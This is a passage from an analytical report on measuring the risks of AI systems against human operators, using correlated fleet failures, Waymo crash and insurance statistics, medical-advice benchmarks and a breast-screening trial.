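which happens when the average delay exceeds 108 units, about 11 times the usual human time. Someone who watched 50 orders would have a 36% chance of seeing no failure at all and would conclude that the AI system was simply faster.

Perrier then simulated a supply chain in which AI took over forecasting, picking and delivery, using only invented numbers. In one version, the average total cost or delay fell from 12.97 to 11.83, and the chance of exceeding 30 fell from 17% to 5%. But the average over the worst 5% of cases, called *expected shortfall*, rose from 50.45 to 63.09. A manager who tracked only the first two measures would have missed this increase.

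Perrier concludes that adopting AI typically lowers the average loss and makes the tail heavier, but his results are mixed. When AI replaced only the picking, both the average loss and the expected shortfall fell. In a second version, which modelled each stage as moving between working and failed states, full adoption raised both. A firm therefore can't use the simulations to predict how AI will change its losses. The method is more useful for finding which unknowns matter, such as whether the delay after a failure is nearer 50 units or 500.

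### A thousand operators and a thousand copies

The loss on the worst day also depends on whether operators fail together. Suppose a company employs 1,000 operators, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and each failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a day whether the operators fail independently or are copies that always fail together.

| 1,000 operators | Expected loss a day | Days without loss | Chance of a $10 million day within ten years |
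|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| One failure in ten shared by all | $10,000 | 41% | 31% |
| All failures shared | $10,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

The independent operators' worst day in ten years would probably cost about $60,000. The copies would usually cost nothing for years and then lose $10 million in a day. In the middle row, only a tenth of the failures are shared, but that is enough to cause such a day.

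The expected losses are equal only if simultaneous failures cost no more than failures spread over time. One stalled car is a nuisance, but 100 cars stalled at once can block every route to a hospital. If k failures on one day cost k² times as much as one failure, the independent operators' expected loss doubles to $20,000 a day, while the copies' rises to $10 million. This difference is in the harm itself and doesn't include any extra weight people may give to large accidents.

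Copies also provide less evidence than the same number of independent machines. If 1,000 copies work for 100 days without failing, the company has 100,000 machine-days of experience, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100,000 machine-days. But a fault that would affect every copy on the same day, such as one triggered by a power cut, has had only 100 chances to appear, so its upper limit is 3% a day.

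### Stalled cars and closed freeways

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so quickly that a backlog formed and some cars waited in traffic. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

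The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, or about 4% of the stoppages. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Human drivers were stuck in gridlock too, so Waymo did not cause all of the city's delays that evening.

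Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. A backlog of this kind can form suddenly. Suppose 20 employees can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for its fleet. A test of a single car would never reveal the problem, and Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

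Koopman and another safety expert, Missy Cummings, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a more serious test than the outage. Waymo has since added a way to alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions with failed traffic lights without requesting confirmation. This should prevent another backlog of requests, but a mistaken alert could now affect every car.

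At least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled together in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, some of them in the middle of roads. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

Waymo's recall over closed freeways involved a shared fault in the driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events on only three dates. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake whenever they reach the same kind of closure, so the 13 events may represent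 only a few independent pieces of evidence.

The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) found no reports of injuries or deaths. Sharing software also made the response faster. Waymo could take the whole fleet off freeways after the May events, and it updated every affected car between June 16 and June 29, whereas retraining as many human drivers would take longer. Shared software therefore spreads a fault to more vehicles but can shorten how long it lasts. A quick remedy can still fail, however, and Waymo's first one, the April restrictions, did not prevent the failures in May.

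### Errors that follow errors

Failures can also cluster within the work of a single machine, as when an agent misreads a supplier's currency and gets every later amount on the invoice wrong. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe such clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

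rate(t) = μ + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past incidents i

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, and φ is the extra risk the incident adds, which fades over time.

Yan and colleagues fitted models with and without this memory to logs from coding agents and tested them on 78 sessions that contained 52 incidents. They did the same with 950 task runs, in which agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions. In both datasets, the models that used past incidents predicted later ones better. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for the coding incidents were provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since an agent may fail repeatedly because its task is unusually hard.

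A supervisor can use the clustering of errors without knowing its cause. If an agent's error probability is normally 0.1% but rises to 2% for the next 50 decisions after an error, checking those 50 decisions would catch about one more error on average. Checking 50 decisions at random would catch about one error every 20 rounds. Clustering also makes the rule of three less reliable, since 1,000 error-free decisions from a few sessions provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

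### What one accident can show

In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured the pedestrian further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, and its programme later shut down.

The accident showed that a car can do serious harm after the first impact if it moves while a person is still underneath or against it, even when another driver started the collision. A test of braking or collision avoidance could miss this. Other Cruise cars ran similar software, so they might well have done the same in the same situation. A similar mistake by a human driver would be much weaker evidence about other drivers. One case can therefore justify taking a whole fleet off the road while engineers look for the cause, even if nobody knows how often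 the situation arises.

A single accident in which a car drags a person cannot show how often cars like it do so. Calculating a rate requires mileage, and Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or none. Even with known mileage, the range would be very wide. If a fleet had one such accident in 5 million miles, the estimated rate would be 0.2 per million miles, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.005 to 1.1, a factor of 220. The estimate would also be too high if the analyst had chosen that fleet because of its accident and ignored fleets that had none.

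A better estimate would break the accident into steps, as Paté-Cornell recommends for rare events. Police records of ordinary crashes could show how often one vehicle throws a pedestrian into the path of another. Engineers could then simulate that situation many times and record how often the software moves the car before the person is clear. Multiplying the two frequencies would give the machine's accident rate, and crash investigations could supply the comparable rate for human drivers who fail to notice someone under their car.

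## Crash and insurance records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the fullest public record for comparing a machine with people, because one operator, Waymo, publishes both its mileage and its crashes. The study by Teoh and colleagues that supplied the fatal-crash rates in the previous section comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compares Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough for a police report per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's crash rate was probably 60% to 75% lower.

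### Deciding which crashes to count

Companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until June 2025, federal regulators required companies to report any contact with an automated car, and one report was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Automated cars also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light bump can cost a lot to repair.

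The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped another quarter, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the incident did not count as a crash. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name. An airbag deployment always counted. A complaint of pain usually did not count if the person then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged that people would have reported 80 of the crashes and might have reported another 79, and they counted both groups. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these 159 crashes.

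The result depends heavily on these judgments. Before the sorting, the sample had 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The researchers set aside 308 of them as too minor. Waymo's true rate would match the human one only if they had misjudged 139 of those, or 45%. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, given that Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

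As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the companies' reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. But they had excluded so many crashes that even 16% of them would change the result. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, not 64, and Waymo's rate was 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. This estimate may still understate the reduction, since police may come to a minor robotaxi collision that two ordinary drivers would have settled between themselves. Two earlier studies, of Waymo's cars and of their predecessors at Google, found reductions of 55% and 64%.

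### Frequency and severity

The rate of injury crashes depends on how often cars crash and on how often a crash hurts someone:

injury-crash rate = crash rate × share of crashes that injure someone

Someone suffered a nonfatal injury in 14 of Waymo's 64 crashes (22%), compared with 37% of the human drivers' crashes, a ratio of about 0.60. Multiplying this by the ratio of the crash rates, 0.32, gives a ratio of injury-crash rates of about 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo's injury-crash rate was therefore about 81% lower than the human drivers' rate. It would have been 68% lower if Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the human drivers' crashes did.

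The evidence on severity is weaker than the evidence on frequency. The records don't show whether anyone was hurt in 7 of Waymo's 64 crashes (11%) and in 5% of the human crashes. Counting every unknown case in both groups as an injury raises the ratio of the injury shares from 0.60 to 0.79 and the overall ratio from 0.19 to 0.25.

Waymo's record is too short to compare deaths, which may be the largest part of the expected loss. As an invented example, suppose a fatal crash costs $10 million, any other injury crash $100,000 and a crash without injuries $10,000. At the institute's rates, human drivers' crashes would then cost about $393,000 per million miles, with fatal crashes accounting for 56% of that. Waymo's nonfatal crashes would cost about $37,000 per million miles, roughly a fifth of the human cost for the same kinds of crash. If Waymo's fatal-crash rate matched that of human drivers,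 its total loss would be only 35% lower than theirs. The total would be 80% lower if its fatal-crash rate were reduced by the same proportion as its injury-crash rate.

### Empty cars

The injury share is low partly because many of the Waymo cars were empty, which has nothing to do with how well they drove. Thirty-one of the 64 had nobody inside when they crashed, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. Crashes caused only property damage for 25 of the 31 empty cars (81%) and 18 of the 33 cars with passengers (55%).

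In the other 45% of the crashes with passengers, someone was hurt or the records don't say whether anyone was. The comparable share for human drivers is 42%. Waymo's crashes may therefore be less severe only because some of its cars were empty, though 33 crashes are too few to be sure. Waymo's cars also crash less often. If all of them had carried passengers, and 45% of all their crashes had involved a known or possible injury, the rate of such crashes would still have been about a third of the human rate.

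Waymo replies that its injury counts include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Its crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer hard crashes per mile, but it doesn't show that a typical Waymo crash is milder than a typical human one.

Empty driving also adds exposure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so each mile with a passenger takes about two miles of driving. If that also held in the institute's study, Waymo had about 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate rather than 68%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because human taxi drivers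 also drive empty between fares.

By Waymo's figures, its injury-crash rate is 82% below the human rate, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. This threshold is much higher than Waymo's own. Waymo argues that it would cause a net rise in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The five-mile calculation assumes that passengers would otherwise have gone by car. If they would have taken a train or stayed at home, most Waymo crashes add to the total.

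### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's comparison covers far more driving than the institute's. The newest release, from September 2026, includes 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Atlanta and the four cities in the institute's comparison.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
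| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The reduction is largest for the worst crashes, which suggests that severity has fallen as well as frequency. But the first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo uses police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Two missing serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

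Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. This estimate is the difference between the cars' actual crash count and a hypothetical count for human drivers, so it depends on the human benchmark. Benchmarks can differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million human miles, while the institute's figure is 1.27.

### Why the San Francisco benchmarks differ

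One reason for the fivefold gap is that Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises that rate by 47%. The institute instead tried to remove the equivalent crashes from Waymo's record. Waymo's method assumes that unreported human injuries resemble the minor ones that companies have to report, and it applies a national estimate to individual cities, although underreporting may vary between them. The institute's method relies on its researchers' reading of short accounts, often with passages blacked out.

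Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, because taxis spend more time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. They average 3 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix of streets would average 4.4. Waymo makes this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) reports that, in data to July 2024, the adjustment raised the benchmark by an average of 29% across its cities for injury crashes and 18% for airbag deployments.

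Together the two corrections multiply the benchmark by about 1.9, leaving a factor of about 2.8 unexplained. The choice of years explains little of this. The institute's human rate for San Francisco was 1.39 in 2022 and 2023 and 1.09 in 2024, when recorded mileage rose by 29%, perhaps because of a data error. Using the earlier rate would still leave a factor of 2.5.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of area. The institute used the whole urban region, including Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo's cars drove almost entirely in San Francisco during the study. The other cities support this explanation. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmarks are 1.47 and 1.44 times the institute's, which is almost exactly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. The ratio is much larger in San Francisco, where the two areas differ most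 obviously.

The institute's benchmark is therefore probably too low for a car that stays in the dense part of the city. Waymo's benchmark is more relevant but depends on more assumptions, and Waymo chooses the adjustments while having an interest in the result. However, it publishes the data that others need to repeat the calculation.

The corrections affect the San Francisco result more than the overall conclusion. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury-crash rate across all cities would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Without the average adjustment for street mix as well, it would be 66% below. The airbag comparison includes no correction for unreported crashes, and without the street adjustment the reduction would be about 79%. Waymo's own injury rate for San Francisco (0.67) is still 47% below the institute's human benchmark (1.27), and this comparison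 is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that the institute would have left out.

Confusing the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in crashes, as with the two fatal-crash benchmarks in the previous section, can change the comparison as much as any of these corrections. Nationally, there were about 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles in 2022, but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

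### Results by city

| City | Police-reportable crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 (institute): Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 (Waymo): Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 (−76%) | 0.56 / 1.95 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 (−35%) | 0.67 / 6.71 (−90%) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 (−71%) | 0.86 / 2.49 (−65%) |
| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 (+3%) | 0.52 / 3.25 (−84%) |
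| Atlanta | not covered | 0.81 / 6.44 (−87%) |

San Francisco has the smallest clear improvement in the institute's data and the largest in Waymo's. The institute's result there reflects both the area and how California's police keep records. According to Waymo's release notes, the state's police reports systematically miss crashes that only damage property. In the institute's data, 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes were missing. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate, similar to the reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles, though Waymo had only five such crashes there. The institute's figure of 35% for the improvement in San Francisco is therefore probably too low.

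The opposite bias may affect Phoenix, where police reports include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. The institute did not adjust the main results for this difference but tested how much it mattered.

In Austin, Waymo's rate comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Two crashes are consistent with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the result shows neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments are both more than 80% below its benchmarks.

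The cities also made up different shares of the human and Waymo miles in the institute's overall comparison. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, and Phoenix for 43% of the human miles and 56% of Waymo's. This made little difference to the result. If people had driven Waymo's mix of cities at their own local crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

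In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute says that consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. Waymo's injury rates are fairly consistent, ranging from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks vary twice as much proportionally, from 1.95 to 6.71, so they largely determine where Waymo appears to do best.

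*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Whether the total harm from crashes rises depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace.

### Roads, light and types of crash

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the institute's study, so the researchers removed the 22% of human crashes that happened there. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, but says it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The record therefore provides the least evidence about one of the places where the cars have recently failed, as in the closed-freeway recall.

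Waymo's smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes. Up to June 2026, it had 88 such crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from its benchmark. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the benchmark. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier collision, also had a relatively small reduction of 59%.

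In rear-end crashes involving a Waymo car, the Waymo car is usually the one hit. In the institute's data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front in two crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were hit from behind in 13, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, though the interval just includes no difference. A car can do little to avoid an inattentive driver behind it, but it can sometimes provoke the crash by stopping unexpectedly. Among the front-to-rear crashes of all automated cars, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. In at least four crashes, then, the automated car may have been mainly responsible although it was the one hit.

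The institute found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in only one crash type, collisions with cyclists, where Waymo's rate was 19% higher. This estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. In data covering five times as many miles, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated cars were generally less likely than people to crash in similar situations, but 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely while turning. The study compared crashes with one another and had no data on miles driven in each condition. A fleet that does twice as much of its driving at dusk as another will have about twice the share of its crashes then,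 even if its cars handle dusk as well as midday. The crashes also happened before Waymo had driven most of its driverless miles.

Waymo's later record makes a general weakness in turning unlikely, since much turning happens at intersections, where its crash reductions are now largest. The record provides less evidence about how lighting affects its cars. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human ones happened in the dark, but the crash rates can't be compared because nobody knows how many miles each group drove in the dark. The researchers also counted dawn and dusk as daylight, so the concern about those hours remains untested for Waymo's current cars.

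### Other companies

These results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Of the 159 crashes that the institute judged serious enough for a police report, 50 involved Cruise's cars, 10 involved Zoox's, and 10 involved other companies' cars. Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates without the companies' mileage, which no national rule requires them to publish.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an older comparison, found a large difference between companies in San Francisco, using mileage they had reported to California regulators. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles, close to the 15.5 of human Uber drivers. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later commercial service. The comparison with Uber is doubtful, since human drivers may leave out minor contacts that the robotaxi companies had to report. But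 Waymo and Cruise followed the same federal reporting rules. Cruise had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles and Waymo had 14 in 995,000, so Cruise's rate was over four times as high. That gap is almost certainly too large to be due to chance alone, though different streets and hours may explain part of it.

The institute wants companies to report their monthly mileage by location and whether a human was supervising. It also thinks reading every crash account will be unsustainable as fleets grow. The federal rules of June 2025 should reduce the work, because they exempt many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. A company must still report a smaller crash if its car hit the other vehicle, but not if the other vehicle hit its car. No human crash data are collected under that rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing its rate for all crashes, including the most minor, with a human benchmark.

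### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because an insurer has a similar record for both kinds of driver. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which other people demand payment for harm they blame on the car or its driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance, so Waymo's rates were 88% and 92% lower. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be as small as 71%.

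The age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims per mile than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically or warn of a collision. By these figures, drivers of the newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

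Unlike crash counts, liability claims depend on who was at fault. If a human driver runs into a stationary Waymo car, the institute's study counts it as a Waymo crash, but the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. Since other drivers cause many of Waymo's crashes, we should expect its liability claims to fall further than its crash rate. Claims are the right measure for an insurer that covers Waymo, but crashes of every cause are a better measure for a city that wants to know how many people will be hurt.

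The Swiss Re comparison covers how often people claim but not how much the claims cost, and an insurer's expected loss depends on both. With 88% fewer property claims, the break-even severity ratio is about 8, so Waymo's average property claim would have to cost about eight times as much as a human driver's to cancel the advantage. For injury claims the ratio is about 12. Differences that large are unlikely for property claims, but the cost of injury claims varies much more. Suppose an average property claim costs $5,000 and an average injury claim $25,000. Human drivers would then cost their insurers about $39,500 per million miles and Waymo about $3,800. If one of Waymo's two injury claims had instead cost $1 million, its figure would have been about $42,000, slightly more than the human one. The human average comes from a very large number of claims, so it already includes such expensive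 claims in roughly the right proportion, which an average of two claims can't do.

Liability claims also leave out repairs to the insured car. An insurer that covers those repairs has to consider how often a light bump ruins a sensor, because sensor damage could make the average repair claim more expensive even if automated cars have fewer claims.

The average insurance claim may rise even if driving becomes safer, so looking only at the average can make automated cars seem more dangerous than they are. Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, expects fewer minor claims as automated cars spread. Suppose human drivers have 90 claims of $3,000 and 10 of $50,000, for an average of $7,700. If automated cars prevent 60 of the small claims and none of the large ones, the average rises to $14,750, but the total falls by 23%.

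The same magazine describes a way to estimate the risk without data from driverless miles, by subtracting the human crashes caused by phones, fatigue, impairment and inattention. This gives a 45% reduction in crashes, well below the reduction in Waymo's record. The estimate leaves out crashes caused by speeding and misjudgment, which automated cars may also reduce, but it assumes that the cars add no new kinds of error.

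The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an American trade group, does not yet consider the evidence sufficient for its members to price automated miles differently from human ones. It first wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). But it doesn't dismiss the technology, and earlier in the year it told a Senate committee that automated cars could reduce both the frequency and the severity of crashes (NAMIC, 2026).

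Jang shows how far the existing data go. Actuaries give a city's own record a weight Z between 0 and 1, called its credibility, and give the remaining weight to the average of similar cities:

estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z, the weight given to a city's own record, grows with the amount of driving and with how much cities really differ. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang calculated weights between 0.12 and 0.46. The average was about 5.6 reported crashes per million miles. For a city whose own record showed 4, the estimate would be 5.4 at the lowest weight and 4.9 at the highest. Because every weight is below 0.5, an insurer should rely more on the average than on a city's own record, even after 116 million miles. The data cover crashes reported to regulators, most of them minor, so they don't show what a claim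 would cost.

More miles would help less if the software keeps changing. Jang treats each software release as a possible change in the risk. More than 90% of the miles come from three metropolitan areas, and they are spread thinly over many versions. In its July presentation, APCIA (2026), another insurers' association, asked that insurers be able to identify each vehicle's driving system and software. Without that information, an insurer can't tell whether last year's claims involved the software the car runs today.

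## Trials that compare experts, AI and the two together

Waymo's crash record leaves some doubt about how much of its advantage comes from the streets and hours its cars drive. A controlled comparison removes this kind of doubt by giving every operator the same cases or assigning cases at random, so no operator gets an easier set except by chance. If the invoice company gave the same 1,000 invoices to its human and its machine, any difference in their losses would have to come from how each handled the invoices. Some medical comparisons also grade how much harm each error could do, which makes them especially useful for estimating expected loss.

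### Grading the harm in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a test built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The researchers chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and altered the details to protect the patients. They then made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, which brought the total to 1,100 tasks. Each case has a list of about 42 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic.

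Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and the middle of the scale is for actions of uncertain value. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. A strong answer was to cancel the next infusion and refer her to an allergy specialist, while a weaker one was to give the infusion under closer monitoring.

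The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The harm from an omission depends on who reads the advice. A doctor may arrange an obvious follow-up visit even if the model did not mention it, but a patient acting alone may not. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The rates therefore show what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. However, an incomplete answer can look complete, so a busy doctor may not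 notice what is missing.

To combine errors of different sizes, the researchers gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, a much wider range than the fourfold one Rabanser and colleagues used for AI agents. They chose these weights because similar weights ranked the models in nearly the same order, and did not try to estimate the loss from each harm. With these weights, ten moderate errors (80) count as worse than one severe error (24). If the severe error were a death weighted at 200 times a mild harm, it would count as worse than the ten moderate errors.

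### Doctors with and without the assistant

The same researchers ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with a chat assistant based on GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant.

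This doesn't show that doctors cause more severe harm than the models, because the study scored the plans with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included, both weighted by severity. A doctor with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 scores 0.74, and so does a model with the two figures reversed. Their expected losses could be very different, because the doctor rarely recommends anything harmful but leaves a lot out, while the model includes nearly every appropriate action but adds many inappropriate ones. Doctors may also have left out counselling and follow-up that they didn't think the task required, and the researchers raise the same possibility for the models.

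The choice of grader also affects the results. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different language models scoring answers showed almost no agreement on the absolute scores. The grader in *First, do NOHARM* agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its task was easier because it only had to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated.

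Newer models still miss serious illness. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, the company's own benchmark from late 2026, ranks 20 models on 900 cases, 640 of them serious. Cortico reports that the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 12 of the serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 14, or about 2% each. But Astra missed 11 of the 25 pancreatic cancer cases, which is 44%, and only about 0.5% of the other serious cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same developer, also missed 11 of the 25. A hospital that relied on the overall rate would greatly underestimate the risk to patients with pancreatic cancer.

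### A trial with patient outcomes

Grading advice shows potential harm, but a trial can follow what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two radiologists with radiologists assisted by AI, and did not test AI alone.

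The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The results are still compatible with an 18% increase, which would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

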